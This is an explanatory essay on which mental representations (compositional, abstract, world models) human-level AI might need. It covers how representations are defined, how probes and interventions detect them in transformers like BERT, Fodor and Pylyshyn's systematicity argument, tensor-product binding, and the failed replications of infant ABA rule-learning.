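# Which representational capacities human-level AI needs, and whether discovering regularities in mental representations would count as progress

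## What a mental representation is and how one is found in a network

A human-level AI could do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers disagree about what it would need inside it. Many think it must represent the world by combining reusable parts, forming abstractions and modelling how things work. Others expect training to produce whatever internal structure the work requires, or think that only performance matters. Researchers also disagree about what would show that human-level AI is getting closer. One possible sign is a discovery about how mental representations work. In a conversation that the research group AI Impacts published in 2016, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach took such a discovery to be necessary for human-level AI. Both disputes depend on what a representation is and how anyone could tell that a machine has one.

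### Necessary, human or useful

"Human-level" describes what a system can do. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a simple standard, that a machine can do every job people do for pay. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) cite Nilsson in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* and complain that AI researchers often confuse human intelligence with general intelligence, and both with human psychology as a whole. The three are different. A machine might do the work of an accountant and a chemist without sharing any of their motives or moods. People may not have general intelligence in any strict sense, since they have failed for generations to solve many social and political problems. And if "general" means able to compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, then laptops already have general intelligence.

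The same confusion affects claims about inner capacities. "Human-level AI needs abstraction" can mean that no system could do the full range of human work without it. It can also mean that people use abstraction to do that work, which is a finding of psychology and leaves open whether a machine could do it another way. Or it can mean only that abstraction helps a system learn faster or from less data.

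Evidence about people does not settle which capacities an AI needs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a network that researchers trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network learned to place the numbers on a circle and add by moving round it. A person working out what time it will be in nine hours more often adds nine and subtracts twelve. That method works, but the network can add without it. Dietrich and colleagues go further and argue that copying human psychology is not on the path to general AI at all. Their argument is a good reason not to treat every human trait as a requirement, but people may still have some of these traits because the work requires them.

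"Necessary" also needs a practical reading, namely that no system anyone could build and train would manage without the capacity. In principle, a system could do without representations by looking up the right response to every possible input in a gigantic table. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) grant this in *What does it mean to represent?*, but argue that there are far too many possible inputs for such a table to work in practice.

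### What makes an internal state a representation

A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that a system uses because it carries that information. The state might be a pattern of neural firing in a brain or a list of numbers in a computer. A mental representation is one that serves thought in a person, an animal or, by extension, an AI system.

"Information" has a technical sense here. Two variables carry information about each other when learning the value of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Write H(X) for the uncertainty about X, which mathematicians call its entropy, and H(X|Y) for the uncertainty that remains after one learns Y. The mutual information of the two is then

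I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If half the sentences in a collection have a singular subject and half have a plural one, there is one bit of uncertainty about which kind of subject a given sentence has. An internal state that always differs between the two kinds removes that uncertainty, so it carries one bit of information about the subject. A state unrelated to the subject carries zero bits.

Information in this sense is everywhere. Tree rings, an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), carry information about a tree's age and would do so even if no mind had ever existed. The relation also runs both ways, since smoke carries information about fire and fire about smoke. The definition therefore also requires that the information be used. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a paper map of Toronto, which carries information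 about the city's streets and about the kind of ink the printer had in stock. A visitor who navigates by the map chooses turns based on the streets it shows, and none of those choices depend on the ink, so for that visitor the map represents the streets but not the ink. If the visitor only used the map to mop up spilled milk, it would represent neither the streets nor the ink.

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya think that a state can carry information and affect what happens next without being a representation. In a row of falling dominoes, the fall of the second tile carries information about the fall of the first and knocks over the third. But the push from the second tile fully explains the third tile's fall, so adding that the second tile "represents" the first explains nothing more. Unlike the second tile's fall, a true representation on this view can be active when its object is absent,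 and it can be wrong.

A walker's idea of a snake is an example of a mental representation. Some state of the walker's brain is usually active when a snake is near, and it makes the walker step around the snake. A piece of rope can trigger the same state, which then misrepresents the rope as a snake. The walker can also think about snakes when none are near, such as at home while deciding which boots to pack.

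A parallel case in a network is a language model filling the gap in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". The right word is "is", although the nearest noun is plural. Part of the network's internal activity differs according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and the choice between "is" and "are" can depend on that part. If the activity takes its plural form for a singular subject, the network has misrepresented the sentence, and this error explains the wrong verb. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a small network that judges whether two things are the same. When the network outputs the wrong label, one can trace the mistake to an internal state that represents different things as the same. A network can also have activity for an object that is absent. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers tracing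 the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, found that it activated features for a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to it.

Fields differ in how much they require of a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, distinguishes states that merely carry information, states whose information is useful and in a format the system could use, and states that the system does use. Machine-learning researchers often require only that a state carry information, so they count any activity between a network's input and its output as a "representation" of the input. Format matters because a system can contain information in a form it can't readily use. The signals leaving the retina contain everything needed to tell a cat from a dog, but the brain has to process them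 much further before the difference is easy to read off.

There is no agreement on whether the possibility of error belongs in the definition. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that accuracy and success are different things. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways will still serve a driver who never leaves them. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya are much stricter and require that the system itself be able to find out that it was wrong, as the walker can by touching the rope. A network that sorts faces by age might label a young face with painted wrinkles "old". On their view, the network has made no mistake of its own, because it responds to wrinkles and the wrinkles are there. They conclude that ordinary one-way networks like this do not represent at all. By that standard, a frog that keeps snapping at dots on a screen would not be representing flies either, which is hard to accept.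 Information plus use is a more practical test for asking what a machine needs to do human work. The ability to notice one's own errors is better treated as a further capacity, which much human work plainly draws on.

### What settles the content

Even if a state carries information and the system uses it, a theory of representation still has to explain what the state is about. People sometimes see faces in electric outlets, and Baker and colleagues ask what to make of a brain region that responds in the same way to faces and outlets. Judged by information alone, the region is never wrong, because it reliably signals "face or outlet". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells a version in which a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger. The theory then has to explain why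 the state means "dog" and not "dog, or horse in poor light".

On informational accounts, which go back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state's content comes from what it reliably indicates. For Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if this is certain given the state and normal background conditions. The disjunction problem arises directly for these accounts. Fodor also required that a representation affect behaviour in ways that make sense as reasoning.

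A map represents a city because the distances between marks on the paper mirror the distances between places. On structural accounts, a mind or network might represent a domain in the same way, by mirroring the relations within it. Yetman cites a colour experiment by Patel and Pavlick, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical colour codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairings were random. When they rotated the whole system of codes, which changed every pairing but preserved the relations between colours, the figure was 36%. Memorised pairs could not have helped with the rotated codes, so the likelier explanation is that the model had picked up how colours relate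 to one another.

Teleosemantic accounts, associated above all with Ruth Millikan, explain representation by function. On this view, the frog's fly-detecting cells represent flies because evolution kept those cells for catching flies, so when they respond to a dot on a screen, they misrepresent it as a fly. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a living person. This Swampman has no evolutionary past, so on the classical version of the theory its thoughts are about nothing. Landau and Keren recount Nicholas Shea's reply that Swampman's states would come to have content once it began to learn from its successes and failures. The reply matters for machines because they are trained but did not evolve.

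Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions of all these accounts, with training taking the place of natural selection. Their evidence that the models have representations is stronger than any evidence about what those representations represent. For example, a state that differs between singular and plural subjects, such as "author" and "authors", could represent the number of authors or only the form of the word. Yetman deliberately stays neutral on that question.

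### Composition, abstraction and models of the world

Three kinds of representation dominate the debate about human-level AI. One is compositional representation, in which a complex representation gets its meaning from its parts and the way they combine. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) asks the reader to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Using only concepts they already have, readers can picture this crab without ever having seen one, and can work out that it is going downhill and that its gown may be flapping. Yetman uses an example from arithmetic. A multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12, whereas a system that represents numbers by their parts and has a rule for combining them can go on indefinitely.

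Abstraction means representing what different cases share while leaving out what differs, so that the representation applies to new cases. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya point out that people appear in societies, riots and ballet companies, and that fish have faces too. A learner that had to relearn faces in each setting would waste most of its effort. They also calculate that a system in which any of N known facts about a thing can call up any other needs about N² connections without a shared node for the thing, and 2N with one. For 100 facts, that is about 10,000 connections compared with 200.

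A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which a system can use to predict or plan. Mice have "place cells", brain cells that each fire when the mouse is at a particular spot. Baker and colleagues discuss evidence that these cells can also fire in sequences that trace a route through a maze the mouse has never run. Such a sequence could help the mouse choose where to go next, though it doesn't indicate where the mouse is now.

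Behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a system has any of these. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who gets a call on the way home and collects her children from school, setting off from somewhere she has never started before. She may have a map in her head. She may also have tried every street, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in town. She would reach the school in all three cases, and a wrong turn would not prove that she had no map, since roadworks could have blocked the way. Psychologists have to infer the difference in people from well-chosen tests, but researchers studying a network can also look inside it.

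### Reading and changing the activity of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 that fills gaps in sentences. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the list for "admire" can include information from "teachers", and a further step updates each list separately. The network uses the final lists to compute a probability for each word that could fill the gap or come next. The network's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular sentence. Researchers look for representations among the activations.

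A list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Much research rests on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that moving a point along the direction makes the concept more or less present. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, nobody has rigorously proven this, though experiments like the following give good support to a weaker version.

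A probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen variable from a network's internal activity. To build one for the number of the subject, a researcher

1. collects sentences and labels each one "singular" or "plural";
2. runs them through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activity at one layer and position;
3. trains the predictor to guess the label from the recorded numbers alone, typically by a weighted sum of them;
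4. tests it on sentences that played no part in its training.

If the probe predicts the subject's number well, and better than a suitable baseline, the activity carries information about that number. Researchers keep probes small because a large one could compute the answer itself from information that the network has no means of extracting. A failed probe proves less than a successful one, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

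An intervention is a change made to a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Shrink the list to two numbers to see the arithmetic. Suppose the probe's weights give the direction b = (0.6, 0.8), with positive scores for singular, and the activity for "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy" is h = (2, 1). The score is λ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the probe's guess is "singular". The researcher now replaces h with

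h′ = h − αλb,

where α sets the strength of the change. With α = 1 the new activity is (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0: the information along this direction has gone. With α = 2 it is (−0.4, −2.2), which has a score of −2, the mirror image of the original. Whatever lies at right angles to b stays as it was. The researcher lets the network carry on from the altered activity and looks at the verb. If the network uses this direction to keep track of number, "are" should now win.

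Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran this experiment on BERT with sentences of this shape. They used up to eight directions, finding each by training a new probe after erasing the directions already found. Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. After they flipped the activity along these directions at every position in the eighth of its twelve layers, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. This reversal is persuasive because merely destroying the information, or damaging the network at random, should have lowered accuracy to about half. To check for side effects, they also moved words that are neither nouns nor verbs along the same directions, which left BERT's predictions for them intact. Moving those words along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of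 how badly it predicts, about 53-fold.

One limit of the experiment is that its headline figures come from α = 5, which pushes the activity four times as far to the plural side as it had been to the singular side, possibly further than any real sentence would. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The state is also not in one place. When Hao and Linzen changed only the activity at the subject's position in that layer, BERT still got 57.5% of the verbs right. BERT does not have a single code for number either. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that erasing the code for the number of verbs from the activity at a noun did not hurt BERT's performance, which suggests that nouns and verbs have largely separate codes for number.

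### Why a readable state may go unused

Without the intervention, Hao and Linzen would have known only that grammatical number could be read from the network. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that a probe can also read information that is no help in the task a network was trained on. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, most of the probes' scores for tense fell to between 60% and 63%, which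 is still above chance.

A probe can also compute the answer itself. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a powerful enough probe of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in a board game, might extract the moves and reconstruct the board from them, even if the network had no representation of the board. Or the probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany its target. Yetman recounts how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that told true statements from false ones by a language model's activity. When they inserted a "not" into the statements, the probes' accuracy collapsed, in some cases to below chance, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, here as a practical problem for engineers.

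The clearest demonstration comes from small networks trained on a task whose requirements researchers know. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate from the network's activity how many brackets were open at each point, but erasing the directions the probe relied on made no difference to accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for cutting a link at random. However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the computation that determines where attention goes, they found that the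 same directions played a part in it.

Larger networks show the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for truth in a language model into many component features. The features that aligned best with the probe were often not the ones that drove the model's answers. Features chosen for both alignment and how active they were changed the answers 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as features chosen for alignment alone.

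A state can also affect a network's output without being easy to decode. In transformers that count objects in pictures, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that activity in the middle layers influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from it. In the final layers, the count was easy to read from the same positions but no longer affected the answer. An intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove that a state is unused either, because a network can have two states that each suffice for the same output. Similarly, Yetman remarks that a house set on fire by a pan of grease and a bolt of lightning at once would have burned down without the lightning. To detect such redundancy in a network, a researcher has to disable the two states separately and then together.

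## The case for structured, recombinable representations

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The most influential argument for compositional representations starts from this fact. The argument is about human minds, but it matters for AI because much human work depends on distinguishing between such sentences.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Connectionism, the practice of modelling the mind with neural networks, became fashionable in the 1980s. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that it could not explain thought. Both sides accepted that minds contain representations but disagreed about whether those representations have parts.

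Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a complex mental representation contains simpler ones, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. A machine of this kind might follow the rule "whenever an expression of the form 'P and Q' appears, write down P", which works for any P and Q, however long. In the networks they criticized, one unit might stand for "A and B" and activate another that stands for "A". The label that researchers give the first unit contains an "A", but the unit itself does not, and changing the labels would not change how the network runs. Fodor used the term "language of thought" for a system of mental representations that has parts and a syntax (rules for combining the parts). Such a system need not resemble English or any other spoken language.

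Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought is productive, meaning that there is no limit in principle to the number of thoughts a person can think. It is also systematic, meaning that whoever can think one thought can think its rearrangements.
2. Representations with parts and a syntax explain both facts.
3. In a network whose representations have no parts, systematicity would be an accident.
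4. A network model of the mind is therefore either inadequate or merely a description of the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

Of the two halves of the first premise, productivity is easier to doubt. People readily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", and the chain could go on. But the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people soon get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. But nobody understands infinitely many sentences, so they based their argument on systematicity, which doesn't require assuming an unbounded capacity.

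Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Since understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts don't have such gaps either. They expected the same to hold for most animal thought. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. Reasoning is systematic in the same way. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store."

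If the thought that John loves Mary has the same parts as the thought that Mary loves John, anyone who can think one can think the other. The parts must also keep their meanings from one thought to another. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. That inference is only valid if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

A connectionist could build a network that has a unit for each thought and another for its reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the theory would then permit systematic minds without explaining why we find no others. It would equally permit a mind that could simplify only an arbitrary subset of its premises. They accepted that a network could run a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do, but they thought connectionism would then be a theory of how the symbol system is implemented and would leave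 the psychology unchanged.

That last step matters much less to an engineer than to a psychologist. A network that implements a symbol system has structured representations, so an AI that needs them can get them that way. The argument's lesson for an engineer is how much a system would have to store without shared structure. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, one can form 100 million simple thoughts about who did what to whom. A system that stored each separately would need 100 million entries, whereas one with reusable parts needs 1,100 and a way of combining them. In practice, a system that has to read contracts or case notes needs some form of sharing. The argument gives weaker support to the claim that the sharing must involve symbols with literal parts.

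### The binding problem

To combine parts, a system has to keep track of which part plays which role. For example, to apply the rule "if x sells y to z, then z owns y" to "Ann sold the boat to Ben", the system attaches Ann to x, the boat to y and Ben to z, and concludes that Ben owns the boat. Attaching values to variables in this way is called variable binding. The rule works for any seller, goods and buyer, but if the system swaps Ann and Ben, it wrongly concludes that Ann owns the boat. The problem of how a brain or network keeps track of these attachments is called the binding problem.

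A network that represents a sentence by adding up the features of its words can't represent who does what to whom. If it represents John by the numbers (1, 2) and Mary by (3, 1), the two add up to (4, 3). Whatever the network adds for "loves", the total is the same for "John loves Mary" as for "Mary loves John".

Separate features for John as the actor and Mary as the target could instead distinguish the two sentences, but Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this approach fails when there are two facts to represent. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would become a set containing John-as-actor, Bill-as-actor, Mary-as-target, Sally-as-target, loving and hating. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" would become the same set, so the set doesn't determine whether Mary is loved or hated. More specific features, such as "John as the one who loves Mary", would fix this but would require about as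 many features as there are sentences. And since John-as-actor and John-as-target would be unrelated features, systematicity would again be an accident.

In *The Best Game in Town*, the philosophers Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum cite a binding failure in the image generator DALL-E 2. In tests published in 2022, it could not reliably distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon".

### Smolensky's tensor products

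The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way for networks to bind roles to their fillers (the items that fill them) without written symbols. Each role and each filler has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to its role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product. It then adds the results for all the bindings in the sentence.

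Keep John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one be (0.8, −0.6). Each binding is a grid of four numbers:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| Mary as loved one | 2.4, −1.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| "John loves Mary" (the sum of the two) | 3, −1 | 2, 1 |
| "Mary loves John" (worked out in the same way) | 2.6, 1.8 | 2.2, −0.4 |

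The two sentences now differ. To find out who the lover is in "John loves Mary", the network multiplies each row by the lover role and adds up:

top row: 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

bottom row: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The answer is (1, 2), which is John. Asking with the role of loved one gives (3, 1), which is Mary. Retrieval is exact because the two roles are at right angles and each has length 1. If the roles had been (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap, asking for the lover in the same way would have returned (2.8, 2.6), a blend of John and Mary.

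This method can mix up facts that share the same roles. "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" has two lovers and two loved ones, so the sum of all four bindings doesn't show who loves whom. The network can prevent this by binding each whole fact to a further role, such as "first fact", but each round of binding multiplies the size of the representation. With 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, a simple fact takes 1,000 numbers, a fact inside another takes 10,000, and one more level takes 100,000.

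Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that tensor products only simulate compositionality, because the original elements do not survive the binding. John's (1, 2) appears nowhere in the grid for "John loves Mary", but the network can recover it exactly. The network can also operate on the grid without taking it apart. Multiplying the grid by another, with rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96), turns it into the grid for "Mary loves John". The top left number, for instance, becomes 3 × 0.96 + (−1) × 0.28 = 2.6. The same multiplication swaps lover and loved one for any pair of people. The process therefore responds to structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said thought requires, even though the parts are not physically present in the grid.

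Their complaint about accidents still applies, since someone had to choose the roles and the multiplication, but it applies to symbol systems too. A symbol system could have a grammar that allows "John" only before the verb, and it could then express "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Systematicity follows from having parts only if the rules for combining them are general, and symbolic and connectionist theories both have to explain why they are. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, add that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main difference between the two camps.

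Later accounts also explain how symbols could arise from processes that contain none. Take a pattern T that, when given two items, always returns the first, and a pattern F that always returns the second. Define "p and q" as whatever p returns when given q and F. If p is T, the result is q, and if p is F, the result is F. So the result is T only when p and q are both T, which is how "and" behaves with true and false. These rules don't mention truth, but T comes to stand for "true" because of how it interacts with the other patterns. A program that looks for patterns of this kind has learned to represent numbers, family trees and recursion, and a neural network could carry out the steps. Such accounts agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that thought uses symbols. But they also address where symbols come from and how a learner could acquire new ones, so "merely implementing" a symbol system involves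 much of what one would want to know to build a mind.

### Evidence for a language of thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied heavily on examples from language. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for language-like representations in vision, infants and animals, where language seems least involved. They list six properties of a language of thought and expect them to occur together, though a system could lack some.

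A representation has discrete constituents when it has separate parts for a thing and for each of its features. The phrase "pink square" has them, because one can delete either word and keep the other, whereas in a drawing of a pink square the same patch of ink shows both the colour and the shape. Visual memory for objects behaves more like the phrase. People can forget a book's colour and still remember that it was open, or the other way round. The same pattern appears in similar experiments where people repeat irrelevant words throughout, which makes it hard for them to describe the objects to themselves.

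Role-filler independence means that a role and the item filling it each stay the same when the other changes. In one experiment, people searching for pictures of a particular arrangement, such as a phone in a cup, were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. Their visual systems had apparently registered containment separately from the phone and the cup.

A representation with predicate-argument structure picks out a thing and attributes a property to it, as the sentence "that is red" does. When people track moving objects on a screen and one passes behind a barrier and comes out a different colour, they still treat it as the same object if it reappears in the right place. They often remember an object's colour without using it to decide which object is which. The visual system seems to have a marker for the object, like "that", and to attach "red"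 to it.

Griffin, an African grey parrot, took a version of a test of reasoning with logical operators, which are symbols such as "not" and "or". An experimenter hides one reward in one of two cups and another in one of two further cups, then shows that one cup is empty. Only the other cup in that pair is now certain to hold a reward. Griffin chose that cup on nearly every trial, when guessing would have succeeded a third of the time. The test uses two pairs because an animal choosing between only two cups could avoid the empty one without inferring anything about the other. Children of two and a half pass the test with two cups but fail it with four.

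A representation is inferentially promiscuous if it is freely available for reasoning, without deliberate effort or words. In one experiment, four-month-old infants watched two objects perform their functions, such as a marker drawing and a knife cutting. The objects then appeared one at a time from behind a screen. When the screen came away to reveal only one object, the infants looked longer, which suggests that they had used what they knew about the objects to infer that there should be two.

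The last property is abstract content, which leaves out details specific to any one sense. Bumblebees that had only touched objects in the dark could later recognise them by sight.

These experiments are good evidence that parts of a language of thought are widespread, but they don't show that any one of these systems has all six properties. As far as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know, nobody has looked for logical operators in the visual tracking of objects, and Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022) grant in *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought* that the evidence for such operators in perception is thin. Not everyone accepts that Griffin used "or" and "not", either. The psychologist Susan Carey, who helped design the four-cup test, has suggested that those who reason by exclusion may imagine one possibility at a time. Chimpanzees seem able to consider more than one possibility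 at a time. When they could not see which of two boxes held food, they pulled the ropes on both, and when the boxes were transparent they pulled only one.

If bumblebees have abstract representations of shape that they can use in deciding what to do, as the results from animals suggest, then representations with these properties are far from enough for human-level intelligence. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also accept that minds use other formats, such as images and associations, so their evidence doesn't suggest that an AI should use only symbols.

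### Infants and the pattern ABA

In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues reported the best-known evidence that people can use variables almost from the start of life. Seven-month-old infants listened for about two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" in an artificial language. Some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti" and "li na na". Then each infant heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light. Each sentence repeated until the infant looked away, and the researchers measured how long the infant looked at the light.

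Infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 showed this preference. They could not have relied on which syllables tend to follow which, because they had never heard the test syllables. A second experiment used sounds chosen so that infants could not succeed by learning sequences of phonetic features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants, and again 15 of 16 looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. Infants in these experiments might only have noticed whether a syllable came twice in a row, so a third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain such a repeat. All 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. In the researchers' simulations, a simple recurrent network, a popular kind of model at the time, could not distinguish the new sentences because what it learned about one word did not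 carry over to others. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

In *Dog is a dog is a dog*, Saffran, Pollak and colleagues (2006) got similar results from seven-month-olds who saw the patterns in pictures of dogs and cats, which suggested that the ability was not specific to language. But the original result has not held up well. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues repeated the original experiment in four laboratories with 96 infants and the same recordings, and the infants looked equally long at both kinds of sentence. The paper also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which the effect depended on the type of stimulus, such as speech or other sounds.

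Visser and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, then tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, using a modified version of the task. The study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the design and planned analyses before the results were known. It found no significant preference, and a Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect. Neither age nor growing up with more than one language made a significant difference. *Brief Report: Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and again found no evidence that they had learned the rule.

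Infants might still notice such patterns without showing it in how long they look. Adults can see that the first and last syllables match in both "wo fe wo" and "ga ti ga". But the experiment is no longer good evidence that people have this ability at seven months, before they have learned much language. That leaves more room for the view that people learn rules over variables through experience, and that a machine might therefore learn them too.

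### How systematic is human thought?

The argument from systematicity is strongest if people can always rearrange their thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves said it was uncertain exactly how systematic and compositional natural languages are. Idioms are an obvious exception, since knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help anyone see that "the man kicked the bucket" can mean that he died. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues leave open whether all the representations they discuss are fully systematic.

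Smolensky thought that context affects meaning much more widely. "Coffee" may mean grounds in a can, berries on a tree or a hot drink in a man's hand, and he expected a network to represent it somewhat differently each time, with only a family resemblance between the versions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the inference about turtles and Ferraris would fail if "slower than" changed its meaning between premises, and that nobody had explained what kind of resemblance would be close enough to preserve the inference. Their reply works well for comparisons and logic, where the meaning has to stay fixed, but is less convincing for "coffee", which readers need context to interpret correctly.

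Human reasoning is uneven as well. "All birds fly" and "penguins are birds" together imply that penguins fly, but people often reject valid arguments like this because they know the conclusion is false. This suggests that people don't reason by logical form alone, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point to evidence that form still has an effect. People are slower and less confident when logic and belief conflict, even if the experimenter asks only whether the conclusion is believable. Those who get the logic right can usually do so under time pressure and while holding other things in memory.

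If human systematicity is broad but imperfect, it is weaker evidence for a strict symbol system, because a network with approximate roles and fillers would also handle most rearrangements but do worse on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can judge which description fits better by looking at where people's errors fall. They can study the same question in machines by testing trained networks on new combinations of familiar parts.

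### Davis and Marcus's list

In Communications of the ACM's *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus draw a broader set of lessons for AI from psychology, linguistics and philosophy. They offer eleven:

1. No single principle explains intelligence. Seeing a colour works differently from planning a holiday.
2. Minds have rich internal representations. Someone who knows that Kennedy visited Berlin, and that Berlin is in Germany, can infer that he visited Germany.
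3. People abstract and generalise. They know what a sister is, and not only which pairs of people are sisters.
4. Cognition is highly structured, with many specialised parts. Drinking tea takes grasping, balancing and thirst.
5. Even simple tasks can use several tools. English speakers may form "walked" by a rule and recall "sang" from memory.
6. Thought and language are compositional. "The sailor loved the girl" can become part of "Maria imagined that the sailor loved the girl".
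7. People combine what they sense with what they already know, so the same mark can look like a letter in one context and a number in another.
8. Concepts belong to theories. Children insist that a raccoon is still a raccoon after surgery to make it look like a skunk.
9. People understand causes, often without the details. They take aspirin without knowing the biochemistry.
10. People keep track of individuals, such as their own car with its dent and its new transmission.
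11. People probably start life with some knowledge of objects, space, quantity and other minds.

Davis and Marcus present the list as a guide to what has worked, and do not think that machines must copy the human mind. They wrote soon after the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and their examples of machine failure are now out of date. For instance, they complain that BERT could not reliably give the number of trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another, a question that language models can now answer easily.

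The items also differ in how necessary they are for human-level AI. An AI needs some of them to do human work. An accountant can't confuse two clients, for example, so an AI that replaces one must keep track of individuals and of who owes what to whom. But no job requires a machine to form "walked" and "sang" by different mechanisms, as long as it gets both right. Innate knowledge mainly makes learning easier. Davis and Marcus argue that learning from a blank slate is needlessly hard, but a machine can learn from far more words than any child hears, so it may be able to learn what a child is born knowing.

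## The case for an internal model of the world

A system could recombine its representations freely and still be unable to predict what happens when someone pulls the bottom box out of a stack. To predict that, it has to represent how boxes behave. People make such predictions all the time, and many researchers think an AI doing human work would need a world model to make them too.

### Craik's small-scale model

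The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism may carry in its head a small-scale model of the outside world and of its own possible actions. The organism can then try out several actions in the model, choose the best one, and prepare for situations before they arise. Engineers do something similar when, before building a bridge, they calculate whether it will hold.

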